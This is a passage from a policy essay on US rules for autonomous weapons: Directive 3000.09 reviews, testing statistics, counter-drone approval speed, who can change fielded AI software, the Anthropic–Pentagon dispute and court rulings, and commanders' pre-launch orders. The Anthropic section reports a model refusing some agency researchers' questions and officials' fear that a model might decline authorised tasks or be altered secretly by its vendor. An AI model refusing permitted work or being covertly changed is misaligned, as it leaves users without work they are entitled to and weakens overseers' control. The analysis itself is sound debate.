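Each exemption depends on how people intend to use the weapon as well as on how it works. An automatic gun that shoots down drones approaching a base while an operator watches needs no senior review. The same gun needs review if a commander moves it forward to hunt vehicles on a road, even if its software is unchanged. Combatant commanders are responsible for preventing such a change of use without specific approval. This duty would extend to the head of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes as a twelfth combatant command.

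The 2023 revision also removed a sentence about jamming. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its communications link, the 2012 text barred it from selecting targets that no operator had chosen. The outcome is probably similar under the new text, because a drone designed to select its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption and needs the three signatures. The removal may only change the emphasis, since the 2012 directive also let senior officials approve weapons outside its exemptions.

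In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The 2012 directive listed three officials, joined by "and", who could request a waiver, but it did not let them request one for the legal review. The 2023 directive lists four officials, joined by "or", and drops the exception for legal review. On paper, the waiver is therefore easier to request and broader. But a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. A field commander who urgently needs a weapon has to persuade one of the four officials to request a waiver.

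### What the tests can establish

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including the exempt ones, go through testing. Testers must check hardware and software, run realistic trials against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After the main operational trials, they test further changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much extra testing a new mode of behaviour needs.

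The directive asks for "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. It adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never attacked would achieve that. Omitting a maximum rate is reasonable in a document that covers everything from ship defences to loitering munitions, but it leaves officials to choose an acceptable rate for each weapon. A commander who never learns that rate cannot do the kind of calculation set out earlier for the two thresholds.

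Rare errors also take many trials to find. Suppose testers fly a munition 30 times and it never attacks a wrong target. If its true error rate were one flight in ten, it would have a clean record only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If the true rate were one in a hundred, it would have a clean record about 74 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). So 30 clean flights are fairly good evidence against the first rate but almost none against the second. For equally good evidence against the second, testers would need roughly 300 clean flights, all in conditions like those of the war.

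### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a procedure. The United States has never ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, its lawyers carry out a preliminary review before the decision to develop the weapon and a full review before fielding. The services must also review modifications.

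In a weapon review, lawyers judge whether a type of weapon is lawful in its expected use, leaving decisions about each attack to the commander. These questions are easy to separate for a rifle, because lawyers can decide that the rifle and its ammunition are lawful without considering whom a soldier will shoot. With the tank-seeking munition, the classifier partly determines what is attacked, so the lawyers must examine how well it distinguishes targets from everything else. Their conclusion depends on test results for one version of the software in certain surroundings, and both the software and the surroundings can change.

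The directive requires developers to demonstrate, before a weapon is fielded, that they can reprogram it rapidly. This makes sense, because an enemy who hides tanks under tarpaulins will defeat a classifier that nobody can retrain. But each retraining produces a munition that differs a little from the one the lawyers reviewed.

The directive requires a new senior review only when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that the new version falls outside their approval. Small changes can add up to such a difference. Suppose the strict threshold from the earlier example starts with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and each monthly update raises this rate by a tenth while detection stays the same. No single update looks important, but after twelve the rate is 0.1 × 1.1¹² ≈ 0.31 per cent. In the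 box with five enemy vehicles, the share of accepted targets that are correct falls from 78 to about 53 per cent. Read literally, the rule covers this case, because each new version must be compared with the approved one, but a programme office that compared each version only with last month's would miss the change.

A weapon that learns during operations is harder to review, since it has no release date on which lawyers could examine the new version. A state could forbid learning in the field and send every retrained version back for testing. Or it could approve any behaviour that stays within set limits on targets, places and error rates, and withdraw the weapon if monitoring shows that it has exceeded them. The directive points towards the second method, since its fielding checklist requires monitoring that can detect changes in data, surroundings and use. This method only works if somebody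 can measure errors in combat, where wreckage is often out of reach and nobody may know what a munition hit.

An old approval is less useful to a field commander once the software has changed. An approval from March is good evidence about the software as it was in March, but by October the commander needs to know which version is in the launcher and whether anyone has tested that version.

### The overdue update and the dispute over its scope

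President Trump ordered a new revision on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also orders safeguards against suppliers disabling military AI. The memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year afterwards. No updated version had appeared in public by 4 December 2026, so the 2023 text was still the latest available. The department may have a revision it has not released, as it did with its new targeting doctrine in April.

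Yearly review would be a large change for a document that went more than ten years between editions. A weapon might enter development under one edition and come up for fielding under the next. Commanders could get rid of an outdated restriction sooner, but the permitted uses of a weapon could also change after they had trained with it.

The memorandum gives only general guidance on what the update should contain. The update should ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also asks for AI that is controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If applied strictly to single weapons, that standard would be more demanding than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Horowitz's missile would fail it once launched. The words "as needed" probably leave enough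 room to avoid that result. The policy that Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* places accountability for AI inside the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators, so the approving officials would presumably remain insiders.

Analysts disagree about what the directive should cover. Bondar and Mande, at CSIS, propose counting the software that directs drones as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets by itself. They argue that this follows from the existing definition, which depends on what the human does, not on what the system is made of. In a July 2026 Just Security article, Noah Tan argues for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them, as the title indicates.

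The difference matters when a force connects separate products. A brigade might have drones that attack only targets an operator has selected, and software that proposes targets to that operator. Neither needs senior approval. If someone then lets the software send its choices straight to the drones, the combination selects and engages targets by itself. On the CSIS definition, the software would clearly need both reviews once it could work this way. For the reviews to apply under the present text, officials would have to treat the software and drones together as one weapon system. Combatant commanders would also have to notice the change, because they must not let anyone use exempt weapons as autonomous ones without approval.

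Officials can probably read the present text to cover this case. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to function. That definition supports a narrower update, which could state that linked software counts as part of a weapon system. The update could also settle whether an operator's selection still holds after a tank formation scatters, the problem that Just Security raised.

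The broader proposal has a drawback that CSIS does not work through. At one point Bondar and Mande extend the scope to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include software that only recommends targets or moves ammunition. Battle-management software changes far more often than a missile does, so if three senior officials had to approve every substantial change, commanders would wait for tools that soldiers still supervise. But a narrow definition could leave out agents that later stop relying on human judgement. NDTV reports that the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents for commanders, which officials described as keeping human judgement at the centre of targeting. A software setting would determine whether a later version still did so, and the directive's scope should depend on that setting.

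### Whether faster approval gives commanders more choice

While an update to the directive was pending, the Pentagon sped up approvals for systems that detect and stop drones through a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that officials must now treat delay in approving these systems as an operational risk.

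According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally complete weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Officials must use relevant earlier approvals and test data, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If testing indicates low or manageable risk, officials can grant interim or conditional approval. An official who refuses a request must document the reasons and send them to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If there is no answer after 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

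A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, changed some of the routing for legal reviews. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, completed reviews now go to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

The announcement lists no change to the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09. Many counter-drone systems would not need those reviews, since they jam drones or defend a base under an operator's supervision. The new memorandum affects how soon commanders get counter-drone systems, but it leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Separate guidance in December 2025 had already authorized commanders of domestic bases to act against drones beyond the base perimeter (Smith, 2026, *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS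 Guidance for Homeland Installations*).

Whether this gives discretion back to commanders depends on what caused the delay. If a jammer has passed its tests and is waiting only for a radio frequency, or for a second service to repeat the first one's safety review, faster approval gives the commander another option with little loss of evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that the department also wants to shorten network approvals for tested systems to days or weeks. Most of the memorandum deals with such delays.

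Interim approval, by contrast, can put a system in use before the remaining evidence is complete. The commander gets the choice earlier but takes on a risk that testers might otherwise have measured. It is right in principle to count delay as a risk, since a base without defences may lose aircraft or people while officials deliberate. But weighing delay against the risk of a faulty weapon requires an estimate of how often the weapon fails, which the missing tests would provide. Thirty trials without a failure might justify "manageable risk" for a jammer at a remote airfield, but they would be weak evidence for an automatic gun beside a town, where it might mistake a light aircraft for a drone.

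Reusing approvals raises a similar difficulty. Unlike a finding that a battery will not catch fire, a finding that the software rarely shoots at the wrong object may not carry over to another base, because it depends on what else is flying there. The safety rule partly allows for this by requiring the same use as well as the same system, but officials who describe the use loosely could count both a desert range and a city airfield as "base defence".

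The incentives also favour approval. An official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, while the announcement includes no similar requirement for an approval that goes wrong. The rule may correct a habit of caution among officials who are blamed for accidents but not for delay. It could also lead them to approve a doubtful system and leave the commander to discover its faults.

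Not all commanders put speed first. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of U.S. Special Operations Command, said at an annual special forces conference in Tampa, Florida, that troops have to be "very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. Commanders who receive a system under interim approval can be that careful only if they have a list of what the testers have not yet tried and are free to leave the system switched off.

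## Who can change the software after a system is fielded

If the enemy starts covering its tanks with tarpaulins and the company commander's munitions stop recognising them, somebody has to retrain the classifier. That takes the original training images, the training code, and engineers who understand both. Often only the vendor has all three, but it lacks recent pictures of the covered tanks, which the commander has.

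Whoever can make such a change keeps some authority over the weapon's behaviour after the purchase. A general cannot simply order it, because contracts and technical access determine who is able to do the work. Besides the vendor and the unit, there is usually a programme office, the government team that manages a system's purchase, upgrades and upkeep. A typical division looks like this, though a contract can alter any row:

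| Change | Who can usually make it | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the classifier | Vendor, or a programme office that owns the code and the training images | Units send images and report errors |
| Installing a new version | Programme office, after testing | Vendor supplies the version; units load it |
| Changing the threshold or the response to jamming | Unit, if the designers made it a setting | Programme office can lock the setting |
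| Fitting another payload or antenna | Unit with a workshop | Programme office can forbid it |
| Changing the licence terms | Vendor and contracting officials together | Units work within the terms |

Who can change the software depends largely on what the government bought. If it bought only the finished program, it needs the vendor for every correction. If the vendor then goes bankrupt, the unit is left with a classifier that gets worse as the enemy adapts. If the government also bought the code and the training images, the programme office can make changes itself or hire a rival firm. Buying these rights costs more, and they are worth little without engineers who can use them.

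Some vendors can also update a fielded system remotely. A vendor with a network connection to the launcher could send a corrected classifier overnight. It could also change the classifier without telling anyone, and the commander would then launch a munition that behaves differently from the one the unit trained with. Cutting the connection removes that risk but delays every correction.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. Claude is not a weapon, but court records describe who can change it after delivery. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type into it. Engineers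 cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so they improve it by training a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement without Anthropic's supervision before the Pentagon approves it. This account relies on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut.

Under that arrangement, the vendor decides what the next model will be like, and the department decides whether to install it. An officer using the current model does not need to worry that it will change during an operation. The licence can still limit what the officer may use it for.

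### What Anthropic and the Pentagon asked for

Those terms caused a public dispute in 2026. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's version of the company's usage policy permitted uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. While the limits applied, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so it evidently did not regard them as a security risk then.

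In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

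Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended excluding autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it, given how grave a mistake could be. The company's main argument for excluding surveillance was that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. In an email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. Anthropic also maintained that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values.

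The parties disagree about how closely Anthropic wanted to be involved in operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. If Michael's account is right, an officer who needed an exception during a battle would have had to wait for the company to answer.

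Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but insisted that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. In his statement, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

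### The designation and two court rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court.

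| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; request for rehearing pending |

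Michael's four-page memorandum contained the government's whole rationale. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In the California case, the government backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. The California court concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. It noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

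The appeals court took a different view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

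On the main technical point, the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that a supplier can constrain operations through training alone, even if it cannot change the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. This is correct and consistent with the thesis that design choices settle battlefield questions in advance. But the same reasoning applies to every company that trains a model, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was unusually risky.

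The evidence specific to Anthropic looks thinner. In one incident, Claude refused to answer some questions from researchers at a federal agency. The California court identified the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and recorded that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticizes the ruling that upheld the designation and says that court relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. According to the California court's findings, any such update would be a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using.

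The two courts also differ about motive, although Mondaq describes the facts and record as the same. The California court treated the designation as punishment for Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court in Washington treated it as a response to the company's refusal of a contract term, unrelated to its advocacy. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, after the appeals ruling, the government could use a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic ones whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

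Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude and to bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

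### Who should decide on lawful uses

The government's argument is partly about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and a superior can relieve an officer, but a company's executives answer to its owners. On this view, if the chain of command wants a lawful use and a contractor forbids it, the contractor has replaced the chain of command's judgement with its own. For a commander, a restriction in the contract works much like the rules of engagement (the orders that state when, where and against whom force may be used), except that no superior wrote it.

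Staffs build plans around their tools, so a plan can fail at a critical moment if a tool is unavailable for one task. The D.C. Circuit accepted as reasonable the department's concern that people might die if a model did not carry out instructions during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses, because this creates uncertainty in operations.

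Anthropic's best argument is that the firm that trained a model has usually seen more of its failures than any customer has, and that a model may be unreliable at a lawful task. A missile maker can similarly refuse to certify its missile below a certain temperature without being seen as seizing command. But a commander who knows the temperature limit can still fire the missile in an emergency, whereas a contractual ban takes away that choice. A supplier that cared only about reliability could publish its error rates and let the government decide.

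Anthropic could reply that the buyer may ignore a warning. The Pentagon's own reviews are supposed to catch an unreliable autonomous weapon before it reaches a unit. If they work, the supplier's ban changes little, since the department would reject the same uses. The ban matters more if officials rush or waive a review, because the supplier's refusal might then be the only check left. The reviews should be repaired if that happens, but it isn't obvious that the supplier should have to give up its ban in the meantime.

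In October 2026, 17 former officials raised a further objection with the D.C. Circuit, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The threat of designation may deter companies less than the officials fear. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly states that its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". If OpenAI describes its contracts accurately, they are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use", unless the department reads the limits as adding little to existing law and policy.

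The two positions are easier to reconcile before a contract begins than during an operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, and nobody in the litigation disputed that the department may choose its vendors. A limit known to both sides in advance narrows command discretion, but a commander can plan around it, much as he would around a weapon's short range or small warhead. If the supplier has to interpret the limit during an operation, however, the limit interferes with command directly. The government has the stronger claim in that case, whether or not the designation was justified.

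### The clause against vendor control

Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 (NSPM-11) directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. The agencies must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

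If the California findings are right, Claude already met most of this standard, because Anthropic could not access a deployed model. It is unclear whether a licence term counts as a capability to "prevent use". The memorandum's wording is broad enough to include one, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions only disabling, degrading and modifying, which suggests a narrower concern with technical interference. It is also unclear whether a model that its maker trained to reject certain requests is "degraded" or is just the product the government bought.

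Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year when national security requires the relationship, and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Outsiders cannot enforce the memorandum in court, so its effect on suppliers depends largely on the contract language that officials write. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

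Under the clause, a vendor could no longer secretly alter the company commander's munitions, but the approval it needs is the "Federal Government's", which a programme office in another state could presumably give. The clause does not require anyone to consult the commander's unit, or even to tell it that the new classifier accepts more lorries than the old one did.

### Bringing development closer to the front

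In Ukraine, some of this authority has moved towards the users. Front-line units request features for Delta and modify their own drones. An officer with an engineer nearby can get a change without a contract amendment.

Such modifications are limited evidence about autonomous weapons because they don't change how software picks a target. A larger warhead changes what a drone can destroy, and a better antenna changes how far it can fly under control. A unit could change target selection only if it could retrain the classifier or adjust the threshold, which would make its engineers designers as well as users. They would know the enemy's latest camouflage, but they would have little time to find out what other objects the new classifier mistakes for tanks.

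The Pentagon wants similarly close ties between operators and developers on a much larger scale. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together and prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. According to a guide in the National Law Review, the small Pentagon office behind the project will recommend how to divide money among the services. It will also try out a new way of buying that is meant to connect operators, developers and manufacturers, and to get systems tested and fielded quickly. The services will apparently keep most of the funding and purchasing.

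By early December 2026 much of this was still a plan:

| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| Project Agincourt and the office that runs it | Operating |
| Buying process that links operators, developers and manufacturers | To be prototyped |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Mission approved, according to the project's leaders; initial capability due by 1 October 2027 |
| Permanent commander | Nomination due to reach Trump by 7 January 2027; needs Senate confirmation |
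| The command's own budget and buying powers | Proposed; may need legislation |
| Component commands in each service | Announced |

The dates come from a one-page memorandum of 30 November by the project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, which Vincent reported on 2 December. In it, they also told the project to send guidance to the forces by 4 December and to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of the month. They wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Sources disagree on whether a new combatant command requires legislation. Vincent writes that it does, but according to the National Law Review guide, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, and only the special budget and buying powers may need legislation.

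Connecting operators with developers should get the tarpaulin problem to someone who can fix it sooner, but it doesn't shorten the tests. Suppose retraining takes five days, testers can fly ten trials a day, and the enemy changes its camouflage every six weeks. With 300 trial flights, the company commander gets the new classifier on day 35 and can use it for a week before the enemy changes its camouflage again. With 30 flights, it arrives on day 8 and stays useful for almost five weeks, but so few trials would probably miss a rare error. A sensible compromise might be to release the early version only for places with little civilian traffic while the trials continue.

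Someone must have the authority to impose that restriction, and it matters whether their organisation is also under pressure to field weapons quickly. A Senate proposal, described in the National Law Review guide, would give a similar robotics command its own budget line and operational test authority. Its officers could then correct a classifier faster than a distant programme office could, but they would also be judging their own corrections.

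## What a commander decides before launch

By the time the munitions reach the company commander, other people have trained, tested and approved their software. The commander exercises most of the remaining discretion by writing one order before launch, which settles questions that would otherwise come up during the fight. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that Pentagon policy explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders little help with using them. He proposes a planning checklist that would require staffs to set flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact, and to narrow the permitted targets for each phase of the operation. Staffs would also have to state why the mission calls for an autonomous weapon, for instance because the enemy is jamming the radio link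 or the unit has no air support.

### The order for the box

For the running example, an order on these lines might look like this (the values are invented):

| Parameter | Order | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enemy armour off the bridge until 19:00 | Destroying tanks matters here only because of the bridge |
| Area | The 10 km by 5 km box, except within 500 m of the village | Few civilians use the rest of the area in the evening |
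| Duration | 18:00 to 18:40 | The traffic forecast is good for about that long |
| Target types | Tracked vehicles with turrets; no wheeled vehicles, no people | Few farm vehicles look like tanks |
| Number of attacks | At most six, although ten munitions fly | Losing six tanks would probably stop the column |
| Weapons control status | Tight, with the strict threshold | Some civilian traffic remains |
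| Abort conditions | A recall signal, or a person on foot within 100 m of the target | The camera can detect people in the open |
| If the link fails | Carry on until 18:40 | The enemy will probably jam it |

The munitions receive every line except the first, the purpose. They have no setting for it, so the commander has to express it through the other seven.

Commanders can do much to limit what the weapon might attack by restricting its search area and duration. In 2018 the U.S. delegation to UN talks on these weapons gave the example of a system confined to an enemy headquarters complex. Since the whole complex is a lawful target, using the weapon there resembles firing artillery at it. The company commander's box contains a public road, so the commander has to rely more on the target profile. Deveraux recounts that the Pentagon successfully tested the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition,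 a small munition that hunted ground vehicles by itself, but never fielded it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, officials thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search area or flight time grew.

Superiors can set some of these limits in advance for every mission. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. He prefers a few explicit prohibitions to a short list of permitted targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, because prohibitions leave commanders more discretion in each mission.

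### Whether weapons control status is enough

*Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in the Claremont Institute's magazine *The American Mind*, argues that the armed forces already have the framework they need in the three weapons control statuses, which air-defence crews and ground commanders have used for decades. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. A commander chooses the status to suit the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and soldiers then fire without asking permission each time.

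The essay would apply the same statuses to autonomous weapons. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, with warships and little civilian traffic, a commander could set the status to tight or free. In the centre of Tehran the status would be hold, and a person would authorise each attack. Doctrine would reserve the most permissive status for places where targets are easy to tell from civilians. The essay's best argument is that a status makes accountability clear because it is "a decision with a name and an owner", unlike a number deep inside the software.

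The statuses are less precise for a machine than for a gun crew, however. A soldier judges what counts as positive identification, but a munition needs a numerical threshold, and the share of its targets that are correct at a given threshold varies considerably from place to place. "Tight" would therefore mean little to the company commander unless testers had attached error rates to it. "Free" works in a sky with hardly any civilian aircraft, but on a country road only the target profile would protect a tractor, because the tractor is not positively identified as friendly. On "hold", a person selects each target, so the munition no longer operates as an autonomous weapon. The proposal handles the hardest places by switching the autonomy off, which is sensible but leaves the statuses to govern autonomous attacks only in the easier ones.

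A status also covers only one line of the order. It doesn't set a duration or a maximum number of attacks, or establish whether destroying a tank would justify the harm to people beside it. The American Mind is right that statuses give commanders a familiar vocabulary, but commanders would still need the rest of the checklist.

### Refugees enter the box after 15 minutes

Suppose everything goes to plan until 18:15, when about 300 refugees come over a ridge into the box. Some are walking, and the others are riding in 40 cars and tractor-drawn trailers. The munitions have destroyed two tanks by then. Four attacks and 25 minutes remain, and more tanks are using the same road as the refugees.

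The munitions go on scoring objects as before, and if the strict threshold performs as it did in tests, 40 extra vehicles add only 0.04 wrong targets on average. Correct identifications are the greater danger, because a munition can recognise a tank, detect nobody on foot within 100 m and attack while a family is sitting in a car 30 m away. The commander's judgement of civilian harm was reasonable at 18:00 but is out of date by 18:15.

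The U.S. rule on time and place doesn't help here. As Deveraux reads it, a weapon that cannot finish within its limits must get new guidance, return to base or destroy itself. These munitions can still finish within their limits after the refugees arrive, because they are inside the box, have time left and are targeting tanks, so the rule doesn't require them to request guidance.

If the link works and somebody reports the refugees in time, the commander can recall the munitions, redraw the box or change the status to hold. If the enemy has jammed the link, the munitions will carry on until 18:40 as ordered, and the commander can only keep back any still on the ground and try to warn the people on the road. A platoon with the same orders would probably see the refugees and hold its fire without being told.

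The commander could have kept more of the decision open by sending the munitions in four waves of ten minutes each. The refugees would then have shared the box with the second wave for five minutes, from 18:15 to 18:20, instead of 25, and the commander could have cancelled the last two waves even with the link jammed. However, short flights waste endurance and leave gaps in which a tank might reach the bridge. Lowering the maximum number of attacks also limits the harm from any mistake that nobody can correct.

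Adding another abort condition to protect the refugees is harder than it looks, because the munitions' sensors detect vehicles and people, and identifying those people as refugees requires a conclusion about who they are and why they are moving. The commander could tell the munitions to stop if they count more than 30 vehicles within a kilometre. This would protect the refugees, but also an armoured column with its supply lorries, which is the most valuable target in the box.

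### Why intent is hard to turn into parameters

The counting rule fails because it replaces a purpose with a measurable test that only sometimes matches it. Deveraux's own examples have the same weakness. He imagines loitering munitions that watch an enemy supply route to cut off ammunition and fuel, and attack when they find three or more vehicles or a bulk fuel carrier. Taken alone, the vehicle count would allow an attack on three cars full of refugees but not on two lorries full of shells.

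A planner can add an instruction for any case that someone has thought of, but commanders write an intent to cover the cases nobody foresaw. Australian doctrine describes mission orders as stating "what not how". An order to a munition is nearly the reverse, since it specifies where to fly, what to look for and when to stop, but doesn't give the reason.

An intent can also contain priorities that the commander has never expressed as numbers. The company commander wants to hold the bridge and spare civilians, and would know what to do if they saw a particular tank beside a particular trailer. Writing a rule for every combination beforehand means deciding how many civilian lives destroying a tank is worth at each distance from the bridge. Most commanders have never had to decide this in the abstract, and might do it badly.

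Michael (2020), then an Air Force major studying at an Army staff school, describes in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* what a weapon would need to operate without close human supervision. Programmers would have to supply the mission orders, the commander's intent, the rules of engagement, the law of armed conflict and the logic to judge whether an attack is legal. The weapon would also need sensors good enough to assess the danger to bystanders. Michael doubts that all guidance is "easily programmable", and would rather see a person acknowledge an order in words or body language than watch a machine blink a green light. A munition's confirmation of receipt shows only that the data arrived, so it can't reveal a misunderstanding the way a lieutenant often does by repeating an order in different words.

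### Bunker's ratings and their revision

*Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) is the most direct attempt to test the doctrine against machines. Bunker rated the U.S. Army's principles of mission command by whether they could apply to armed robots. He began by observing that the doctrine's founders wrote only for people and never imagined such weapons. AUSA, the Army association that published the paper, quotes him as writing that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

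In April 2026 Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) revised most of his ratings upwards in *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*:

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Mixed | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
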